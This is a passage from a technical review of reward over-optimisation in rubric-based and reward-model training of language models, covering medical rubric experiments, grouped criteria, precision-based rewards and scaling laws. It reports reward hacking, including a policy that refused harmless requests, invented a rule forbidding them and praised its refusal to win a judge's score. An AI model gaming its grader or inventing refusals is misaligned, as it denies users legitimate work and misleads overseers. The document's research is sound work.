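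The evidence checks account for only some of the improvement. Removing them lowered the HealthBench result by 1.2 points, while keeping the criteria and weights fixed lowered it by 3.2. Each figure comes from a single training run. The same judge also gives all three scores, so if it wrongly detects a question about location when deciding whether the answer meets the criterion, it may repeat the error when checking the content.

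## When the answer meets the rubric and is still worse

A judge can get every verdict right and still reward a worse answer, because the rubric may not cover what got worse. A more accurate judge can't fix that. To look for such cases, Mahmoud and colleagues returned to the medical run in which GPT-OSS-120B provided the reward, since its scores had stayed close to those of their three-model panel.

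### Judging with and without the rubric

The panel compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's on 500 prompts. When the three models had the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they didn't, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
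| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Concision fell most, as the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The overall rating also fell in the other three runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, it dropped by about 2.3 points in medicine and 1.7 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, it still dropped by about 1.0 and 0.3 points, respectively.

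The models that judged without a rubric still had instructions, which probably affected the result. Mahmoud and colleagues asked them to rate the five qualities in the table and told them that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter answer with none. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained policy's style, so the 78.4% might have been lower with more neutral instructions.

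The effect was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. This may be because the answers grew less on these prompts, from 2,067 characters to 3,444. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest instead that HealthBench's rubrics penalise faults more, but the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the models that gave these ratings didn't see them.

### Rubrics mostly list things to include

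Mahmoud and colleagues think the problem lies in what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from RubricHub. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward avoiding a fault or being correct in general carried 8.6%. The rest fit neither group.

A rubric writer can easily list six things that a reply about a feverish baby should mention, but can't list every way the reply could mislead, ramble or sound too certain, so the policy has a much stronger incentive to add material than to leave it out.

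The trained policy's results fit this account. It met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but its share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It also improved more on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, than on those for specific factual claims, from 21.1% to 33.7%. One stock sentence can satisfy many disclaimer criteria, while a specific claim requires the policy to produce the correct fact.

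Mahmoud and colleagues then compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come mainly from the answers making more claims.

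All this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with more avoidance criteria, so they couldn't show that the imbalance caused the decline. Any reward that encouraged long, detailed answers might have produced the same pattern. They also ran each configuration only once.

### Easy points can replace a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead. With a sum, an answer can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones, as answer B to the parent of the feverish baby did.

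The study calls the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria "coverage" and the score on the clinicians' held-out criteria "appropriateness". One held-out criterion is whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear. The training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Much of the drop came early. When the researchers repeated the runs and tested them every 50 steps, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test.

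One HealthBench prompt consists only of the sentence "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria. One required the answer to recommend care urgently enough and not to bury that advice in other text. The other required it to ask for the missing facts or cover the likely scenarios. In a reply to a different emergency, the policy wrote more than 2,000 characters before it mentioned calling 911.

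DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores, so "appropriateness" here means a model's judgment of how well an answer met the clinicians' criteria. Its agreement with physicians was almost as high as their agreement with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1). It did worst on criteria about how complex an answer should be (0.45 compared with 0.57), which is a weakness in an experiment about answers that include too much.

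### Editing answers to see what earns reward

If a weighted sum rewards easy additions, it should do so even before training. The researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the weighted sum and two alternatives. One alternative groups the same criteria and counts a group only if all its criteria hold. The other, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and adds conditions that make it fail.

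| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unjustified, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase shows that changes of about a point mean little. With the weighted sum, naming an item raised the reward by much more than that, and deleting the most important advice barely lowered it. If the two effects add up, an answer that lost that advice and gained one medical term would score about six points higher than the original.

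Grouping removed the reward for naming an item, but it didn't increase the penalty for deleting the key advice. This is probably because the untrained model's answers already failed most groups and had few points to lose. The grouped reward may therefore do more to discourage padding than to preserve the key advice.

A developer can run this test on any rubric before paying for a training run, using only the judge, some sample answers and a model to edit them. The test shows which changes would raise the reward, although a policy may not discover all of them. It can reveal only the faults that someone thought to test.

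### Criteria that count only together

ProRubric sorts the 20 to 30 criteria of a typical rubric into two to five groups. In medicine, the groups roughly follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what the patient should do next. An answer earns the combined weight of a group's criteria if it meets all of them, and nothing for that group otherwise.

The fever rubric could have three groups:

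| Group | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek care; asks the baby's age | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Recommends fluids; explains taking a temperature; lists warning signs | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **15** | **9/15 = 0.60** | **7/15 = 0.47** |

A's score stays at 0.60, while B's falls from 0.67 to 0.47. B no longer gets points for its question about the baby's age because it leaves out when to seek care.

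The scores depend heavily on which criteria are grouped together. Suppose the rubric paired advice on seeking care with warning signs, paired the baby's age with taking a temperature, and left the other two criteria ungrouped. A would fail both pairs and score 1/15, while B would score 8/15. Grouping therefore helps only if the criteria in a group depend on one another.

Grouping also changes which improvements raise the reward most. If criteria hold independently, meeting one raises the average reward by its group's share of the total weight times the probability that the rest of the group holds, so the policy gains most by meeting the criterion that a nearly complete group still lacks. Suppose a policy asks the baby's age in 90% of answers but says when to seek care in only 10%. Giving the advice on care 10 percentage points more often adds 0.033 to the average reward with the weighted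 sum and 0.048 with the groups in the table. Asking the age 10 points more often would add 0.020 with the sum, but only about 0.005 with the groups.

None of this penalises a fault that the criteria don't mention. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a failure clause, which names a fault that makes the whole group fail. For the baby, it might be "fails if the advice on seeking care comes after general information about fever". If A put that advice at the end, it would lose 8 points and score 0.07, even if it met everything else in the group. In a real rubric about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups, one of which fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

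ProRubric still adds up points from different groups, so an answer can make up for failing one group by passing others. It only reduces the number of separate items that can offset one another.

### What restored appropriateness

The researchers trained the same policy with several changes to the reward or the training setup. Each trained result in the table is an average of three runs.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
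|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

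Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points, about a third of the loss, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Removing most of ProRubric's failure clauses lowered its score to 34.5, so the clauses contributed a little.

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length doesn't explain why grouping the criteria worked better than summing them. Length may still explain some of the remaining loss of appropriateness, since the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Every trained policy in the table that scored above 45 for appropriateness averaged fewer than 5,000 characters per answer.

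A weak KL penalty didn't help the weighted sum. A stronger one restored most of the appropriateness, but coverage ended only 1.8 points above its starting level, so the policy had learned little. Combining ProRubric with the weaker penalty gave a better compromise. Appropriateness fell about six points from the untrained level, and coverage rose about four.

When GPT-5.6-luna replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the scores changed but appropriateness still declined, from 33.7 for the untrained model to 14.4 for the policy trained with a weighted sum. The two judges ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. However, GPT-5.6-luna scored the simple grouping at 22.4 and ProRubric at 20.3, so the benefit of rewriting the groups is less certain than the benefit of grouping.

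### Why length raises rubric scores

Longer answers can score higher on a rubric even without training. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested two models by requesting concise, ordinary or detailed answers to the same clinical cases. The median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 800 to 2,500 for the other, and both models' scores rose with length.

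In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher with all six judges, but length helped only when the extra text met more criteria. Answers from a model that wrote about 230 characters per answer averaged 0.875, while those from a model that wrote about 520 averaged 0.868.

Some benchmarks now subtract points for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional deducts about 2.9 points out of 100 for every thousand characters beyond 2,000. The 10,890-character reply about the baby would lose 26 points. This deduction reduces the reward for padding, but it applies equally to needless text and to an explanation that the parent needs.

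Rubric training can also make medical answers shorter. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the average answer fell from 683 tokens to 364 with its own rubrics and to 425 with human-written ones. It adds that a policy that writes short answers may still be taking other shortcuts.

### Still less appropriate than the untrained model

ProRubric scores 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers argue that the untrained model's cautious answers score well on appropriateness but fail most of the other requirements. They see a trade-off between the two scores and point out that ProRubric beats the weighted sum on both.

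This is partly convincing, since advice is less likely to get buried in a short, cautious answer. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, because the policy that imitated selected answers responded more appropriately than the untrained model and also matched ProRubric on HealthBench (35.1 to 34.7).

Two models that compared answers directly, without a rubric, disagreed about whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's. Among clear and consistent choices, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers 33.1% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them 80.2% of the time. Both usually preferred the untrained model's answers to the weighted sum's, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 65.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 93.6% of the time.

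### Why writing improved

The same weighted sum had very different effects outside medicine. To compare four domains, the researchers used general criteria for appropriateness, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and omits needless material. They also repeated the editing test in each domain, this time adding correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for.

| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding material |
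|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% | +1.3 | +18.9 |

On writing tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 292 of 300 pairs and made no clear choice in the other eight. GPT-5.6-luna preferred it by 266 to 4. So adding up criteria doesn't have to make answers worse.

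The editing test explains part of the pattern. Medicine had the largest reward for merely naming an item and the largest decline. Science criteria often require a whole derivation, so merely naming an item earned nothing, but the policy could still increase its reward by adding unrequested material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given more weight to the extra completeness in science than GPT-5.6-luna did.

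Writing fits this pattern less well, because added material earned nearly as much reward there as in medicine. The researchers suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but they leave the question open. Another possibility is that extra detail often improves a story but can distract a worried parent. The rubrics also differ, averaging 7.5 criteria per prompt in science and 27 to 32 in the other domains, so four domains aren't enough to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

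### How far the two explanations compete

The two explanations are partly compatible. Summing scores lets extra points make up for a missed decision, and having too few avoidance criteria makes those extra points easy to earn. ProRubric's failure clauses address both problems, since each one specifies a fault and prevents the rest of its group from making up for it.

One experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that both changes help. The researchers added a criterion for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with a weighted sum, nearly as much as grouping had, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Coverage didn't fall in either case. But the new criterion measures almost the same thing as the clinicians' criteria, and it made up between a sixth and a third of each rubric's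 weight.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from adding criteria. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model as Mahmoud and colleagues on RubricHub's medical prompts and used GPT-5.4 to compare its answers before and after training. They also measured precision, the share of sentences in an answer that are both necessary and correct.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to untrained | Length (characters) |
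|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two criteria added, for necessity and correctness | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on avoidance criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Adding avoidance criteria or giving them more weight barely improved the results. FORK, the method that Ryu and colleagues propose, checks every sentence instead. A judge decides which criteria each sentence helps to meet, and sentences that address the same criterion share the credit for it, so repetition earns less. The judge also checks each sentence for errors. The reward is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision:

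reward = 2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision)

High coverage can't make up for very low precision. An answer with a coverage of 0.67 gets a reward of 0.31 if only a fifth of its sentences are necessary and correct, which is a precision of 0.20. An answer with a coverage of 0.60 and a precision of 0.80 gets 0.69.

Ryu and colleagues also tried a simple average of the two scores, which lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other. Precision still rose to 55.3, although coverage reached only 26.2. So adding scores doesn't always produce bloated answers. In this experiment, the bigger problem seems to have been that the reward was unaffected by anything in the answer that the criteria didn't address. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' diagnosis, but suggests that adding a few more criteria won't fix the problem.

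The comparison favours FORK somewhat, because the judge, GPT-5.4, used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions to value short, accurate answers, and FORK rewards those qualities directly. With different instructions, the judge preferred FORK's answers to the untrained model's 84.8% of the time, so the result doesn't depend on that one wording.

Stricter formulas aren't always better. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion, and *CARE* (2026) does the same if the answer violates any criterion meant to prevent reward hacking. But in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, removing all credit for a criterion whose precondition had failed averaged 64.0 over three benchmarks, while a weighted sum averaged 66.4. Reducing the credit according to how likely the precondition was to hold, and how much the criterion depended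 on it, averaged 72.6. In the ProRubric experiments, partial credit for each group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3 to 36.8).

Judge errors are one likely reason. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets every criterion still fails a group of three 14% of the time and a group of eight 34% of the time. A strict rule can stop easy points from making up for a missed decision, but it also makes each wrong rejection reduce the reward more.

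## How over-optimisation differs between reward models and rubrics

Policies also exploit learned reward models, and researchers measured this well before rubrics became common. In the main experiment, from 2022, Gao and colleagues tracked how true quality changes as a policy optimises a learned proxy.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold standard. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N sampling, and recorded the gold model's score as optimisation progressed.

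Two formulas fitted the results. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the proxy:

best-of-N: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. In best-of-N sampling with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2 (a KL of 4) and returns to zero when d is 4 (a KL of 16). Halving b would double both the peak gain and the d at which it occurs. The curve for reinforcement learning bends down more slowly, because ln d grows more slowly than d.

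The best-of-N formula, fitted to samples of up to 1,000 answers, accurately predicted the curve for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and fell later. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

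Random noise in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking answers with high proxy scores would then improve true quality by only half as much as the proxy score rises, but selecting more strictly would still raise quality. The gold score falls only if the relationship between proxy and quality breaks down. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, but the policy now writes answers longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error causes most of the decline.

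Later work found similar curves in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods are even more prone to over-optimisation, because their loss acts like a KL penalty only while the policy stays close to its starting point. Yang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained on rubrics.

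Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues have now proposed one. In their formula, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL limit or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If the number of comparisons is the constraint, 300,000 would support a gain only about 40% larger than 600 would. A developer with ten times as many comparisons should raise the KL limit by only about 2.3 (ln 10).

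The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that result barely distinguishes between them. The experiments also only involved selecting or reweighting existing answers, so nobody yet knows whether the formula holds when a policy is trained.

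The square root has a theoretical basis. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average gain can't exceed the square root of half the KL divergence, even with a perfect reward. At a KL divergence of 0.08, the limit is 0.2.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

These curves describe the decline without showing which of the proxy's errors cause it. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues work this out for a simplified case with three assumptions:

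- The true quality of an answer is its percentile among the starting policy's answers, so quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- The proxy score depends only on true quality. The proxy may put answers in the wrong order, but its scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- Training reaches the exact optimum of the reward with a KL penalty, whose coefficient is β.

Their Theorem 1 has two parts. First, the KL divergence depends only on β, whatever errors the proxy makes:

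KL = ((1/β − 1) × e^(1/β) + 1) ÷ (e^(1/β) − 1) − ln(β × (e^(1/β) − 1))

For small β, this is very close to −ln β − 1. Second, the trained policy beats the starting policy with probability

win rate = ∫ q(u) × e^(u/β) du ÷ (β × (e^(1/β) − 1))

where u runs from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of an answer with proxy score u. The exponential explains the result. At β = 0.1, an answer at the top of the proxy's scale has e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of one at the bottom.

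The table gives the win rate for a correct proxy and three faulty ones. One faulty proxy reverses the order within the best tenth of answers, and another does so within the worst tenth. The third ranks the worst hundredth above everything else and orders the rest correctly.

| β | KL | Correct proxy | Best tenth reversed | Worst tenth reversed | Worst hundredth ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
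| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Reversing the order of the worst tenth of answers makes almost no difference, because the policy rarely writes those answers any more. Reversing the best tenth produces over-optimisation. The win rate rises to about 0.92 and then falls towards 0.90, because the policy converges on the answer the proxy scores highest, whose true quality is only 0.90.

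Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward mainly has to tell excellent answers from merely great ones. They also find that a proxy that orders only the best tenth correctly, and misgrades the rest, still comes close to the ideal curve at moderate KL. The last column qualifies their conclusion with a case they don't consider. That proxy orders nearly all good answers correctly, yet strong optimisation pushes the policy's win rate below its starting value of 0.5. The outcome depends on every answer that gets a top score, including a rare kind of bad answer, and this case is closer to what happens in reward hacking.

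The theorem assumes that the proxy depends only on quality, but real reward models often give the longer of two equally good answers a higher score. Rubrics don't fit the theorem exactly either, because they have a limited number of possible scores and many answers tie.

### Refining rubrics on excellent answers

Making a reward more accurate for excellent answers requires examples of them, which the starting policy rarely writes. Stronger models can supply them, but a reward model trained on comparisons of their answers may learn to favour a style that happens to accompany quality in those models. The policy can then copy the style without matching the quality. In the health experiment, adding pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the reward model's training data raised the policy's win rate but not its HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra pairs taught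 the reward model superficial features.

A rubric writer can turn a difference between two excellent answers into a criterion about content, such as "says that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis". The judge then looks only for that content, so writing like Gemini doesn't affect the policy's score. This works only if the writer picks a difference that matters, because a criterion such as "uses clear headings" would reward style again.

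As in the health experiment, GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics to distinguish between the two highest-scoring answers in a pool. It could repeat this for several rounds, with the pool rescored under the revised rubric each time. The researchers varied the pool to find out which answers help most. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row of the table, where they came from 16 strong models.

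| Answers used to refine the rubric | General wins | Health wins | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great pairs from diverse models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

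The wins are against Qwen3-8B, as before. Accuracy is how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers in the strong pairs, and its base version wrote those in the weak pairs.

Better answers in the pool led to better policies, and most of the improvement in accuracy was on strong pairs, as the theory suggests. However, the rubrics that trained the best policy were slightly less accurate on strong pairs than those in the row above, though a gap of 1.3 points on 1,000 prompts may be chance. No rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on even half of the strong pairs, but ties counted as errors, so many of these errors may be ties.

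In longer training runs in health and finance, refining rubrics on four diverse pairs delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. With first-draft rubrics or rubrics refined on a single pair, the win rate and the benchmark score both peaked early and then dropped quickly. With four diverse pairs, both declined only late in training.

### Comparing the risks

| | Learned reward model | Rubric |
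|---|---|---|
| Where the error is | In the network's parameters | In the criteria, the judge or the aggregation rule |
| Whether a developer can read it | No, only test for it | The criteria can be read, but the judge's habits need testing |
| Whether it repeats across prompts | Yes, because one network scores everything | A single bad criterion doesn't, but habits of the rubric writer and judge do |
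| Top of the scale | Usually unbounded, with few ties | Bounded, so good answers often tie |
| Typical symptoms | Padding, lists, jargon, missing caveats | Extra items, stock disclaimers, half-met criteria, padding |
| Repair | New comparisons and retraining | Rewriting criteria or replacing the judge |

A policy is more likely to learn to exploit a reward error that recurs across prompts. A reward model that scores long answers higher encourages padding on every prompt. A wrong dose in one medical rubric affects one prompt in thousands, so the policy is unlikely to learn a habit from it. However, much of a rubric system is shared across prompts. RubricHub's criteria mostly reward including content, so they push the policy to add material on nearly every prompt. A judge that accepts generic statements also does so on many prompts, and Fan and Yoon warn that training can then lead the policy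 to replace the required information with such statements.

Reward models vary a lot in their weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one designed to exploit the reward. On average, they scored the sound answer higher 67.5% to 84.1% of the time. But when the exploit was to remove an answer's hedges, one model scored the sound answer higher only 21.4% of the time, so training with it would strongly reward a policy for dropping its caveats. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of exploit. Gao and colleagues measured the benefit of size within one family of models trained on the same data, so a developer can't use their result to judge which of two unrelated reward models is safer.

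Over-optimisation can lead to longer answers with both reward models and rubrics. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a policy trained with a scalar reward model called WorldPM began writing ever longer answers early in training, under two different algorithms. With a generative reward model, the reward rose steadily, which the researchers take as evidence of robustness. This is weak evidence, though, because the training reward can also rise smoothly when a policy is exploiting it.

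Ties can halt a policy's progress without reversing it. Suppose, in the simplified setting of the theorem, that a rubric gives full marks to the best tenth of answers and ranks the others correctly. The policy can do no better than choose evenly among that tenth, for a win rate of 0.95. Further changes would earn no more reward, so its progress stops there. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes this as saturation from above, in which the policy improves until all its rollouts meet a fixed rubric and GRPO has no score differences to learn from.

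A real judge's errors break the ties between rollouts. Suppose fifteen of sixteen rollouts get full marks and the judge wrongly marks the last one down. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that rollout gets an advantage of about −3.9, however small the deduction. When scores are close to the maximum, the policy may be learning mostly from the judge's mistakes. A reward model rarely gives exact ties, but the small gaps between its scores for excellent answers may be no more meaningful than these errors.

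Repairing a reward model usually means collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers and training again. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, dividing a run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds b × d × ln k to the gold gain. Three rounds would add 1.1 × b × d, and nine would add twice that. Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) roughly match this, since over-optimisation shrank with each round but the improvement levelled off after about three. Restarting from the original policy every round was the most robust choice but left less room to optimise. *HARVE* tries to repair the reward model with fewer resources by editing the layer that produces the score.

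A developer can correct a rubric without training anything, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects before reinforcement learning begins. Correcting rubrics well across a whole dataset still takes work. The refinement in *Chasing the Tail* used 16 answers per prompt, or 80,000 answers for 5,000 prompts, before any criteria were revised. If the fault is in the judge, rewriting the criteria may not help.

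### Are explicit criteria harder to game?

Zhang and colleagues say that explicit criteria make a reward "harder to game", but add that it is unclear whether rubrics reduce over-optimisation. In their survey, Chen and colleagues are more confident and attribute resistance to hacking to the rubric's decomposed structure. But they also cite a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria there is some true reward that the rubric misses completely, so this structure can't guarantee much if the criteria leave out what matters.

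A readable rubric can also be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses tasks in which the evidence doesn't support an answer and an honest reply has to admit this. In one example, a reply that stated a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than the honest one. Anyone could have read the criteria beforehand, but they would have had to think of the dishonest reply to notice the problem.

Training experiments also show that policies can game rubrics. Policies have exploited biases that Wang and colleagues planted in a judge, collected credit that Mahmoud and colleagues found to be undeserved, and given less appropriate medical advice in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. These results don't show whether a reward model would have done better or worse in the same settings.

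Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9, and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores directly. Policies trained with these judges eventually received close to the maximum score from them, while the gold score rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, much as it had with larger proxies in 2022.

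The researchers then had the gold judge write a rubric for every instruction, and gave these rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge both when training it and when using it to train the policy. Its agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but the policies still over-optimised in much the same way. This trained judge still gave each answer a single overall score, though, and the result might differ if an ordinary judge marked each criterion separately.

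Another part of the experiment shows that such tests are hard to interpret. When the small judges learned to reason before scoring, the gold score kept rising. However, one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, earned high scores from the gold judge by refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that forbade them and praising its own refusal. Asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it claimed that the platform didn't allow it to write text. It also beat the baseline about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which GPT-4.1 judged. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might fail once policies could manipulate the grader, and this 8-billion-parameter model could already do so.

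No published experiment appears to have trained against both a reward model and a rubric, under matched conditions, past the point where quality peaks. Weng and colleagues kept the policy, prompts and number of steps the same, but compared final benchmark scores and didn't track a gold score during training. Zhang and colleagues reported the long decline only for rubrics. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that a policy trained with a scalar reward model had a suspiciously high score on WritingBench, but scored about a point lower on the researchers' own test than one trained with a judge that compared pairs. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the reward may not fully explain the difference.

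A matched test would compare two training runs that use the same gold judge and the same fixed budget for using it. One run would use the budget to label pairs of answers for training a reward model, and the other would use it to produce rubric criteria. Both runs would start from the same policy, use the same prompts and optimiser, and continue well after the gold score peaks. The gold score would be plotted against both training steps and KL. The main results would be how high the score peaked, when it peaked and how far it fell afterwards.

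Two more runs would help locate the cause. One would give the rubric to a learned scorer, as Liu and colleagues did, and the other would use the rubric run's judge without the rubric. The test would also need a second gold judge from another company and people to read samples of the answers, because a policy that fools one gold judge would otherwise appear to be the best. Each run would need several repeats, since a gap of a few hundred steps between the points where decline begins could easily be chance.

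## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation during training

Until someone runs that comparison, the safest assumption is that a policy will eventually exploit either kind of reward. The steps below are for training with rubrics, as in most of the recent experiments on monitoring and repair, but comparing a proxy with a gold score works the same way for a learned reward model.

### Before training starts

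Developers should keep a set of test prompts out of training and write the criteria for them separately from the training rubrics. They should also check for overlap, even if the training and test sets have different names. Only 368 of Yang and colleagues' 703 science test prompts were absent from their training data, because the people who built the training data had drawn on the same source.

A gold judge is less likely to share the training judge's mistakes if it comes from a different model family. It can also be much more expensive. Yang and colleagues' gold judge cost 20 times as much per token as their training judge. If each training step has 64 prompts with 16 answers each, the training judge grades 20,480 answers in 20 steps. At that price ratio, and with texts of similar length, having the gold judge grade 1,000 test answers once every 20 steps would roughly double the grading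 bill. Mahmoud and colleagues' schedule of grading 300 answers every 25 steps would add only about a quarter to the bill with one gold judge at that price.

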